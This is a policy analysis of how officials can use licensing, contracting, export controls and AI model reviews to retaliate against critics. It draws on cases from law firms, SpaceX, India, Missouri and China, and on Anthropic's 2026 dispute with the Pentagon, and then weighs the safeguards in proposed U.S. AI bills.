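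Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the ruling against Anthropic, questioned whether precedent let the court decide the security clearance issue at all, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* recounts. The Justice Department has suggested that the court could restore some penalties even if it blocks the others. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the WilmerHale order was "a single, unified act of impermissible retaliation", ABA Journal's *Appeals court shows some skepticism of Trump's effort to punish law firms* reported. If the government wins on clearances alone, officials will know they can use that power against the next critic. They might also be tempted to use export controls, which largely escape judicial review too.

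Zaid's case was argued the same day, and in June the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed it as undecided. The proof of motive is stronger for the law firms than in any of the other American cases, because Trump wrote his reasons into the orders. Clement told the judges that most retaliation claims depend on speculation or a long search for evidence, but that these orders "lay the president's motives bare", according to The Law Reporters' *US Appeals Court Questions Trump's Bid to Punish Major Law Firms*. Even so, nine other firms settled with the administration rather than risk similar orders.

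### Elon Musk's companies under Biden

Republicans make a similar complaint about how the Biden administration treated Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In 2022 Musk began publicly attacking the Democrats and bought Twitter. That November a reporter asked President Biden whether Musk was a threat to national security. Biden said Musk's relationships with other countries were "worth being looked at", though he added that he was not suggesting Musk had done anything wrong.

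The most disputed decision was about an $885.5 million subsidy that the FCC provisionally awarded SpaceX in December 2020 to bring satellite internet to rural areas. The agency still had to judge whether SpaceX could deliver the promised speeds, which involved predicting how a new technology would develop. FCC staff turned SpaceX down in August 2022, citing tests in which the company's service was getting slower, and the commissioners upheld the decision 3-2 in December 2023. Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who dissented, called the decision part of a campaign of "regulatory harassment" and objected that SpaceX did not have to meet its first target until the end of 2025.

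Carr had a point about the deadline, but the staff rejected SpaceX three months before Biden's remark. On the same day, they also rejected LTD Broadband, a small company with an even larger provisional award and no known quarrel with Biden. A fair test would compare SpaceX with other winners whose service was not yet fast enough, particularly any that the FCC trusted to improve.

The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023 for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The department had opened the investigation behind the suit in 2020, under Trump, so it is poor evidence of a Democratic vendetta. The department dropped the case in February 2025, when Musk was working for Trump, which raises the suspicion of favoritism. Biden's agencies also kept giving SpaceX important work. For example, in 2024 NASA chose it to build the vehicle that will bring down the International Space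 Station, under a contract worth up to $843 million.

The federal case is weak by the standard applied to Anthropic and the law firms. Biden's remark would help prove retaliation if an agency had acted on it, but nobody has produced a record like Michael's memo, in which an official counted the company's speech against it.

A case from California is much better evidence. In October 2024 the state's Coastal Commission, mostly appointed by Democrats, voted 6-4 against an Air Force plan for more SpaceX launches from a coastal base. The commissioners had legitimate concerns about sonic booms and about whether private launches should need a state permit. But several also complained at the meeting about Musk's political posts and his role in the presidential election. SpaceX sued within a week, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, took Musk's side. The vote did little practical harm because federal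 law let the Air Force go ahead over the state's objection. If the commissioners had controlled a license SpaceX needed, their comments would have seriously threatened the company.

### Chatbots and politicians in India and Missouri

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but it gave more evasive answers about Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's deputy minister for information technology, wrote that the answer about Modi broke the country's internet rules and criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on current events.

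On March 1 the ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Every language model makes mistakes, so officials could have applied "unreliable" to any of them. The ministry's legal power to require permission was doubtful, but platforms still had reason to obey because Indian law can make them liable for their users' posts if they fail to follow the rules.

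Indian founders and foreign investors protested. Within three days, Chandrasekhar said the requirement applied to large platforms, not startups. On March 15, after two weeks of public criticism and without a court ruling, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for warning labels instead of permission.

The timing and the minister's words suggest that Gemini's answer helped cause the advisory. But the ministry had been warning platforms about fake videos since late 2023, a general election was weeks away, and the advisory covered Google's competitors too. Officials may have used the embarrassing answer as an opportunity to impose controls they already wanted. That would still be an attempt to control political speech, but not retaliation against Google.

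In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used the state's consumer protection law to demand records from Microsoft and three other developers over chatbot answers that, he said, ranked Trump last among presidents on antisemitism. The law forbids deceiving customers, and Bailey treated an unfavorable opinion as deception. Reporters noticed that Microsoft's chatbot had apparently refused to rank the presidents.

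Bailey said in his letters that he objected to the answers the four companies' products gave, so nobody needs to infer his motive. None of the companies was a particular enemy of his. Courts have not settled the harder question of whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. Bailey had already had a warning about using his office this way. In August 2024 a federal judge found that his demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticized Musk's social network, was probably retaliation, and blocked it. Bailey left in September 2025 for a senior job at the FBI without having publicly brought a case against the AI companies.

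### Registration in China

China's government openly controls the political content of AI services, which Bailey could only attempt. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that would undermine the state.

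A 2024 technical standard turned these principles into a test. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 questions to check its model's answers, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents developers from passing with a model that refuses all political questions.

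Chinese officials keep a great deal of discretion over which AI services to approve. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were questioning models at ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies about sensitive subjects, including President Xi Jinping. An employee of one developer said that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company had to ask its peers what to change, and the process took months. Officials had still registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

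China's rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, already required companies to promote mainstream values, so the change was less gradual than Loesel suggests in describing a registration requirement that grew into a test of ideology. China is therefore weak evidence that a cybersecurity review will turn into censorship, but good evidence of how a government can enforce political conformity once developers need its permission. It also shows that precise numbers do not make a review fair if the criteria are political.

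The registration system is mainly a way to prevent criticism, so officials rarely need to use it to punish critics. China's best-known case of apparent punishment was in finance. In November 2020, days after Ant Group's founder, Jack Ma, criticized regulators in a speech, they halted the company's stock market listing, which was about to raise some $35 billion. They cited changes in financial rules, and many economists considered Ant's lending risky. Ma had no independent court in which to challenge the regulators' reasons.

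### What the cases have in common

| Case | What limited the harm | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | The FCC never took the licenses | Strong that Nixon wanted trouble for the Post, weak that he arranged it |
| NRA | Nothing in time to help the NRA | Plausible allegations that no court tested |
| Law firms | Judges, within a day for Perkins Coie | Written into the orders |
| SpaceX's subsidy | Nothing | Weak |
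| SpaceX's launches | The Air Force could ignore the vote | Commissioners' own remarks |
| India | Protests by founders and investors | Suggestive timing and a minister's complaint |
| Missouri | The attorney general's departure | Stated in his letters |
| China | Nothing | Stated in the rules |

In each American case, the target needed something from the government that had little to do with its speech, such as a license, a clearance or a lawful insurance policy. The officials could also usually cite a real problem. New York's insurers had broken the law, and SpaceX's service had slowed down. An AI model's hacking ability would give officials a similar justification, and it is a more serious danger than any of these problems. A real problem makes misuse harder to prove, but it also means some of the accused officials were probably just doing their jobs.

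Courts acted fastest in the Perkins Coie case, where the president had put his motive in writing. They gave the NRA no remedy for an offer that a regulator allegedly made in a private meeting. An AI developer threatened by telephone would be in a situation more like the NRA's.

These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember and write about abuses far more than routine decisions. Suppose officials make 1,000 decisions and abuse their power in 10 of them. If newspapers report eight of the abuses and two of the honest decisions, then 80% of the reported cases are abuses, although the true rate is 1%. The FCC renewed thousands of licenses while Nixon was complaining about the Post, and hardly anyone has written about those renewals.

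News coverage can also lead readers to underestimate how often regulators are used against critics. If another 50 of those 1,000 decisions went smoothly only because a company had quietly given in to a threat, the true rate would be 6%, but the news coverage would be the same.

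## What companies, customers and employees say and do under the threat

Most of the evidence about fear in the industry comes from people who were willing to speak, so companies that quietly gave in are missing from it. Many of those who spoke also had money at stake. Their actions are often better evidence than their statements, because dropping a supplier or publicly opposing the Pentagon can cost a company a lot.

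### What they told the courts

The fullest account of harm to companies other than Anthropic is TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in the D.C. Circuit in April. They wrote of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members use Claude to write and test software, and often cannot tell afterward which lines Claude helped write. Contractors therefore had to check whether they had used Claude in any of their work for the Pentagon, as well as whether they had sold Claude to it. The groups said the Pentagon wanted contractors to start removing Claude within days or weeks, much sooner than its own offices. Some members expected to need at least six months to replace it.

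The groups also predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. In California, trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process".

These members stood to save money if the courts struck down the designation. The April brief also names no affected company and gives no count of the contracts that ended. Its account of the compliance costs is still believable, because the Pentagon's instructions made such costs almost unavoidable. Its prediction that companies might stop selling to the Pentagon is less convincing, because the Pentagon is a huge customer and a trade group can say its members may leave without committing them to do so.

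Microsoft filed a brief in its own name, arguing that Anthropic's products are a fundamental layer of what Microsoft sells to the military, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*. Microsoft had an interest in not having to replace those products, but it also risked losing Pentagon business by objecting. Its brief shows that a large contractor was willing to oppose the government openly, at least when staying silent would also have cost it money.

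Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among them. The signers worked for Anthropic's competitors, so they had less to gain than the contractors did. Irpan (2026) stressed in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that everyone had signed in a personal capacity.

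The signers predict in their brief that others will fall silent, though they spoke up themselves. They are probably not typical. A scientist as well known as Dean could easily find another job, but a junior engineer on a work visa might have agreed with the whole brief and still decided not to sign.

Anthropic told the court that more than one hundred business customers had contacted it with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company. Investors had raised similar concerns. Lin's order doesn't state how many of these customers, if any, canceled their contracts.

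Anthropic also estimated that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. But on March 5, the day after the designation letter arrived, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them.

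Both statements could be true. Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered, while the estimate assumed that Hegseth's much broader ban would also stand. A few large customers can also account for a lot of revenue. But Anthropic had reason to reassure its customers while emphasizing the potential harm to the judge. Nobody could test the estimate, because Lin's March injunction blocked most of the measures.

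### What contractors and developers did

Before that injunction, defense contractors began reviewing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched its Food and Drug Administration work to a competitor's model.

The damage had spread beyond defense to the FDA. But a company that dropped Claude at that point may simply have been doing what its customer wanted. Trump's order covered every agency, and the FDA's parent department had announced that it would disable Claude. The State Department had instructed staff internally to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

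There would be clearer evidence of the threat's effect if companies gave up things their government customers had no power to forbid, such as a contractor's use of Claude for its private clients. The trade groups said their members did not know whether a cloud platform that worked with the military could still host Claude for customers with no government ties. That uncertainty came from Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which had no legal basis. If a platform removed Claude anyway, the threat would have led it to do something the law did not require.

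OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In his leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", but OpenAI was a rival that had just won business Anthropic had lost. The deal is poor evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear, since the company had a commercial reason to want it and Hegseth's January order on contract terms covered every AI supplier. According to Newswav, Altman spoke out against the blacklisting of Anthropic despite the deal.

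Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that in June, while Anthropic was trying to get its models back on the market, other leading laboratories were working out how to comply with the review, even though it was voluntary. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits in late July.

Companies may cooperate in this way without being afraid, because editing a draft lets them influence the rules they will live under. A change in how much notice a developer gives officials before a launch would be better evidence of whether fear is the motive. If a developer gave two weeks' notice before June 12 and two months' notice afterward, for models that were no more dangerous, the export order would be a likely cause.

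### Who still criticizes the administration

In early March, people in the industry were fairly outspoken. *'Bitterly ironic': Trump is wrecking his AI agenda with Anthropic spat* (2026) reported that tech lobbyists, investors and a former Trump adviser were warning the White House that it was undermining its own AI policy. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their bosses to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

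By late June, after the export order, companies seemed more cautious. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, said industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. An unnamed policy adviser who works with major laboratories said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". The harshest critic quoted by name, former Biden adviser Saif Khan, called the system for approving models "almost vibes-based".

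One would expect this if companies were leaving criticism to people who had no model awaiting review, but lobbying in Washington usually works this way too, and reporters there quote unnamed sources about almost everything. The industry also hadn't stopped complaining. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, one of the four groups behind the April brief, said on the record that there was a "real need for a formal process". Executives who had supported Trump's promise to leave AI alone were now asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). The reports suggest that fear grew between March and June, but they don't show how much criticism went unspoken.

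Anthropic itself has remained outspoken. After Trump's and Hegseth's posts in February, it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) observed that Amodei had not tried to win Trump's favor in the ways technology executives usually do. In September, Trump mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October the company told investors it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy and backing political groups.

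Still, Anthropic chose not to sue over the June export order. Its persistence is also a poor guide to what weaker companies do, because it has the money to withstand a conflict. It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), whereas a small contractor might not survive losing the Pentagon as a customer.

### How Anthropic could grow and still lose business

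In the October filing, a prospectus that a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The risks it listed included investigations, the return of export controls, worse treatment in government contracting, and "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff. The visa risk is a practical one because the company won approval for 219 skilled-worker visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*.

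Anthropic also said the Pentagon dispute could hurt its reputation however the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Companies list risks liberally in a prospectus because shareholders can sue them over an omission. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) said such warnings are common, particularly among government contractors, and mentioned SpaceX's filing. Anthropic was also tentative about money, saying it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the government's actions. That sentence, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), gives no amount.

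The closest evidence to a measured loss comes from two unnamed investors, who told the Financial Times that the June shutdown slowed revenue growth before the company rebounded. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* reports their account but doesn't say how much growth slowed.

Meanwhile, Anthropic grew extremely fast. The table combines figures from Particle News, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* and Mowshowitz. The last row multiplies the company's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion by four.

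| Period | Revenue at an annual rate | Dispute with the government |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Contract talks with the Pentagon |
| February 2026 | About $14 billion | Trump's and Hegseth's posts |
| Around June 1 | $47 billion | Section 4713 designation in force |
| July | More than $65 billion | Fable back on the market |
| Third quarter | About $67 billion | Rulings in August and September |

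Weiss Ratings cautions that an annual rate projects a recent period over a full year, and that Anthropic appears to count some sales through cloud partners more generously than its competitors do. But these problems are far too small to account for the growth.

Such growth shows that the dispute did not cripple Anthropic, but it may still have cost the company billions. Nobody can observe what revenue would have been without the dispute. If it would have reached an annual rate of $50 billion by June instead of $47 billion, Anthropic was losing sales at a rate of $3 billion a year even as its revenue more than tripled.

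Anthropic could estimate the sales it lost to the dispute by comparing customers that hold federal contracts with similar customers that don't. If each group was spending at a rate of $1 billion a year in February, and by June the contractors were spending at a rate of $2 billion and the others $3 billion, the dispute probably cost Anthropic about $1 billion a year in sales to contractors. The total loss would be larger if the dispute had also scared off some customers with no government work.

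Revenue growth did slow in the third quarter, to about 45% over the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this to disappointing models, concerns about how long Anthropic retains Fable users' data, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip. These explanations fit the timing better than politics does, because revenue grew by about 144% in the previous quarter, which included nearly all of the Fable shutdown, according to Fortune's November report on a later filing. But customers that reacted to the shutdown by splitting their work among several vendors might have needed a few months to do so, and the lost business would then have shown up in the third quarter.

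### How to measure silence

Self-censorship is harder to measure than lost sales, which show up in a company's accounts, because a speech that an executive decides not to give leaves no public record. Counting the criticism that does appear can mislead, since a dispute like Anthropic's gives people more to criticize. The number of critical statements could double even if half the people who wanted to make one kept quiet. Asking companies directly is not much better, because those afraid to criticize the administration may also avoid admitting their fear, which would itself be a criticism.

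One good test would compare what the same companies say about different governments. If federal contractors criticized federal AI policies less often after February 27 but criticized California's as often as before, a general loss of interest in AI policy probably does not explain the change. A second test would compare the contractors with companies that have no federal business. If those companies also criticized federal policies less often, the contractors may have had a reason other than fear for their contracts, such as approval of a new policy.

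A list experiment, a survey method for sensitive questions, would let executives admit they kept quiet without identifying themselves. The researcher randomly divides them into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "we opened a new office this year". The other sees the same four plus "we decided not to criticize a federal policy because we feared retaliation". Each executive reports only how many of the statements are true. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of the companies kept quiet out of fear.

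Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 175 executives in each group, if their answers varied by about one statement on average. The trade associations could easily find that many among government contractors, but there are far too few frontier developers for such a survey. The best evidence about those developers would be statements that their executives drafted and withdrew, along with the emails explaining why.

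## Which conditions make abuse more or less likely

Officials are less likely to abuse their oversight of AI companies when the law specifies what they should look for, requires them to explain their decisions, and lets someone else overrule them. But these safeguards can also slow action against a dangerous model, and officials can get around most of them.

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 would give cabinet secretaries power to restrict AI models. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, order a developer to restrict or shut down a model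 after a serious incident. Obernolte's bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

### Written criteria

A written criterion limits an official if two people applying it independently to the same model would get the same answer. In the tariff study, for example, officials almost never granted tariff exemptions to products covered by China's industrial plan, even though donations affected their other decisions.

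Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration itself did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. If he is right, the problem in June was more basic than secrecy, because there were no criteria to publish. Ball later joined OpenAI, which gives him an interest in the matter, but he is also criticizing former colleagues. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that senior officials had departed from the spirit of the administration's own AI plan, most glaringly with the June export controls.

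The FRONTIER Act combines exact and vague criteria. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and an official could not easily misstate the size of a training run. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. But the emergency power depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending", and an official could call almost any risk impending.

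Exact criteria also go out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That would stop them from extending the law to a small company they disliked, but also to a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold. The Kill Switch Act instead requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, considering any factors "the Secretary determines relevant". These updates could keep the law current as the technology changes, but an administration could also use them to cover a company that had criticized it.

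### Published reasons

An official who has published a reason for restricting one company's model will find it harder to ignore the same problem in another's. The steel and aluminum tariff program published the requests it received and showed no sign of favoritism, which is modest evidence that openness helps.

The Cato Institute argues that even a heavy-handed vetting system, if Congress set it up, would have to give public reasons and let companies and scientists challenge them. In its view, these requirements would push officials toward at least some objective review.

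The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The secretary may remove details that would expose trade secrets or help an attacker, but must explain each removal. But the first order a company receives is only provisional, and the bill does not require its publication, though Congress would get a copy within three days. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials report to Congress and the company notifies its users, so the public would hear about a shutdown but might never learn the reasons.

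Officials can also publish uninformative reasons. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment, but only if the secretary has already published relevant testing methods. A secretary who never publishes methods would never have to prepare an assessment.

### Deadlines

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when it passes. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The secretary has five days to answer, and if the secretary doesn't, the request is treated as refused. Because the order has no expiry date, an official could keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

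If the order instead ended when the agency failed to act, officials would have to keep justifying it. But an agency as short of staff as CISA might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model back on sale. The rules in the FRONTIER Act are better. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, though the secretary can renew a final order any number of times by making a new finding on the current facts. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order about the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

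Still, the hold in the worked example lasted 45 days, and refusing the official's demand cost the developer $900 million. A 45-day limit would prevent an endless hold but leave an official with a lot of leverage. A first order of ten days would leave much less, and should be long enough to repeat a reported bypass and test a rival's model, though perhaps not to fix a serious flaw.

### Who decides

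For most of the past century, Congress tried to protect some decisions from politics by giving them to independent agencies. Several commissioners, usually from both parties, ran each agency, and the president could dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. This protection made it easier for them to refuse a president who wanted a critic punished. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

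On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that decision 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. Under the Court's test, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". An AI commission that could hold up a company's model would almost certainly meet that test.

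The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Congress keep protecting the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints, so Congress may still be able to protect the people who run the tests.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency. Such an agency could still be expert after Slaughter, but a president could probably fire its leaders at will. Even before Slaughter, independence did not guarantee fairness. Steel found partisan bias in the votes of SEC commissioners when lawyers assumed that a president could not dismiss them without cause.

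The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still set voting rules. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to hold up a model, at least one opposition member would have to agree. If the president fired both opposition members, the remaining three could not hold up any model until the Senate confirmed new members. That would protect a critic of the administration, but it would also leave nobody to stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

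Another approach separates testing from enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation review models, and that the export-control bureau restrict a model only on the center's written finding, so a political appointee would need a technical office to sign the finding. But both offices are in the Commerce Department, under one secretary. The center is also underfunded and has no confirmed director. The council adds that companies may stop sharing information with the center if that information can lead to enforcement, so it proposes review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

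The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to the Secretary of Commerce alone. The secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and would have to consult that official, but would not need the official's agreement.

#### Private verifiers

The bill would also require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a private tester, called an "independent verification organization". If the tester concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

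A verifier that found no such risk would be a valuable witness for a company in conflict with the administration. But the secretary could act without a referral, and the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. The conflict-of-interest rules would cover verifiers' ties to the AI industry, but the greater worry here is that verifiers would depend on the government. The department would have to revoke a license if new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, and officials could easily claim this about a verifier that had contradicted them.

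A foreign government could also give a second opinion, as Britain's AI Security Institute did on Mythos. But Conner noted in October that nobody outside the process knows whether the administration's unpublished framework forbids developers from sharing their models with other governments.

### Fast judicial review

The time courts have taken in these disputes has ranged from one day for Perkins Coie to 200 days for Anthropic's challenge in the D.C. Circuit.

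The FRONTIER Act would prevent judicial review when a company most needs it, because no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would ever decide whether it had been lawful. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution, but this does not clearly cover a claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish a critic. A court might hear such a claim anyway, since judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but the company would lose time arguing about it.

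The delay has a sensible purpose, because a judge with no technical staff might lift an order on the second day and make a dangerous model public again. The bill offers a hearing at the Commerce Department in place of a court. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show "adequate evidence" for it. Anthropic got nothing like that in June. But the secretary chooses the hearing officer and has 30 days to decide. Congress could instead let a judge examine the evidence privately within a week and leave the order in force unless it was plainly baseless.

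The Kill Switch Act would let a company go immediately to the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while considering the case.

### What courts demand when officials license speech

Courts are much stricter when a government requires people to get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled for him and set three conditions for film censorship. The censor must act within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must decide promptly.

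In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city's ordinance let the mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks more or less as he liked. The Court held that a newspaper could challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit, because fear of a refusal might lead publishers to censor themselves. This rule is valuable when officials apply pressure in private, since a company could sue without waiting to be punished. But the rule applies to licensing laws, and the June order says that it creates no licensing requirement.

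Whether these protections cover AI models is an open question. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide which answers a model may give. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine.

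Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law may restrict model weights for the dangerous abilities they enable, because such a law is unrelated to what the weights express. Another Lawfare article says that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. On that view, the government would have to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose.

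A court would probably look at why officials stopped the model. If they objected to its political answers, the case would resemble film censorship. If they objected to its hacking ability, a judge might apply the weaker test that the Supreme Court used for Chicago's park permits in 2002, which requires clear standards and access to a court but does not require the city to sue first. A judge who saw no expression in the model would require neither clear standards nor access to a court. Officials who disliked a model's politics would therefore have a reason to cite only its hacking ability.

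The form of release also matters. Releasing an open-weight model resembles publishing a book more closely than selling access to a service does. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

Congress could act before the legal status of model weights is settled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that this status is unclear but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections. The FRONTIER Act would meet only part of the Freedman standard. It sets time limits and gives the secretary the burden of proof at the hearing, but the company has to bring the lawsuit and show that a final order is arbitrary or unlawful.

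### Equal application

An official who restricts one model should have to say what the government is doing about others with the same ability. This requirement would have been useful in June, when Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything Amazon had demonstrated. Comparing similar cases can also clear honest officials. For example, the best evidence that the FCC did not single out SpaceX is that it rejected another large applicant on the same day.

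The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act imposes no such duty, but its wording gives companies a possible defense. For weapons, a catastrophic risk must involve assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a rival's public model already offers the same help. The secretary could respond that another clause excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Congress should settle which interpretation is correct.

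Comparing models takes time, and a government that has found one dangerous model should not have to test five others before it acts. It could act first and publish the comparison within two weeks. The comparison would help little when a company is the first to build a model with a dangerous ability. It might also show that officials should restrict a rival's model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Developers would have continuing duties, such as protecting their weights from theft, and officials would not need to approve each release. Officials therefore couldn't pressure a company by delaying its approval. But so few companies are large enough that officials could write a rule that looked general but affected only one.

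### How many levers one administration holds

A safeguard on one power does little good if officials can switch to another. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare the government to programmers who keep patching old code. They call the result "regulatory debt", an accumulation of laws written for other industries that officials stretch to cover new technology. Each of these laws is another possible means of pressure.

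The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action taken on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. That might include a threatening telephone call, but the company would have to be willing to complain about it.

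Officials could avoid the clause because it depends on the reason they give. A secretary who could not show an imminent catastrophe might describe the danger as less serious and use export controls, which have fewer safeguards. Weaker evidence would make this more tempting. A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but judges often hesitate to do so in national security cases.

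The clause would also do little to restrict the supply-chain designations. Congress could narrow those separately by restoring the joint recommendation and risk assessment that it removed from Section 3252 in 2024, and by limiting Section 4713 to deceptive acts, as Judge Henderson read it. The Pentagon could still decline to buy a product whose terms it disliked.

State laws are another check, because a president does not control the officials who enforce them. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which the Office of Rep. Trahan says is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. A separate federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Under these proposals, developers would have fewer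 regulators to satisfy, but the remaining regulators would answer to the president.

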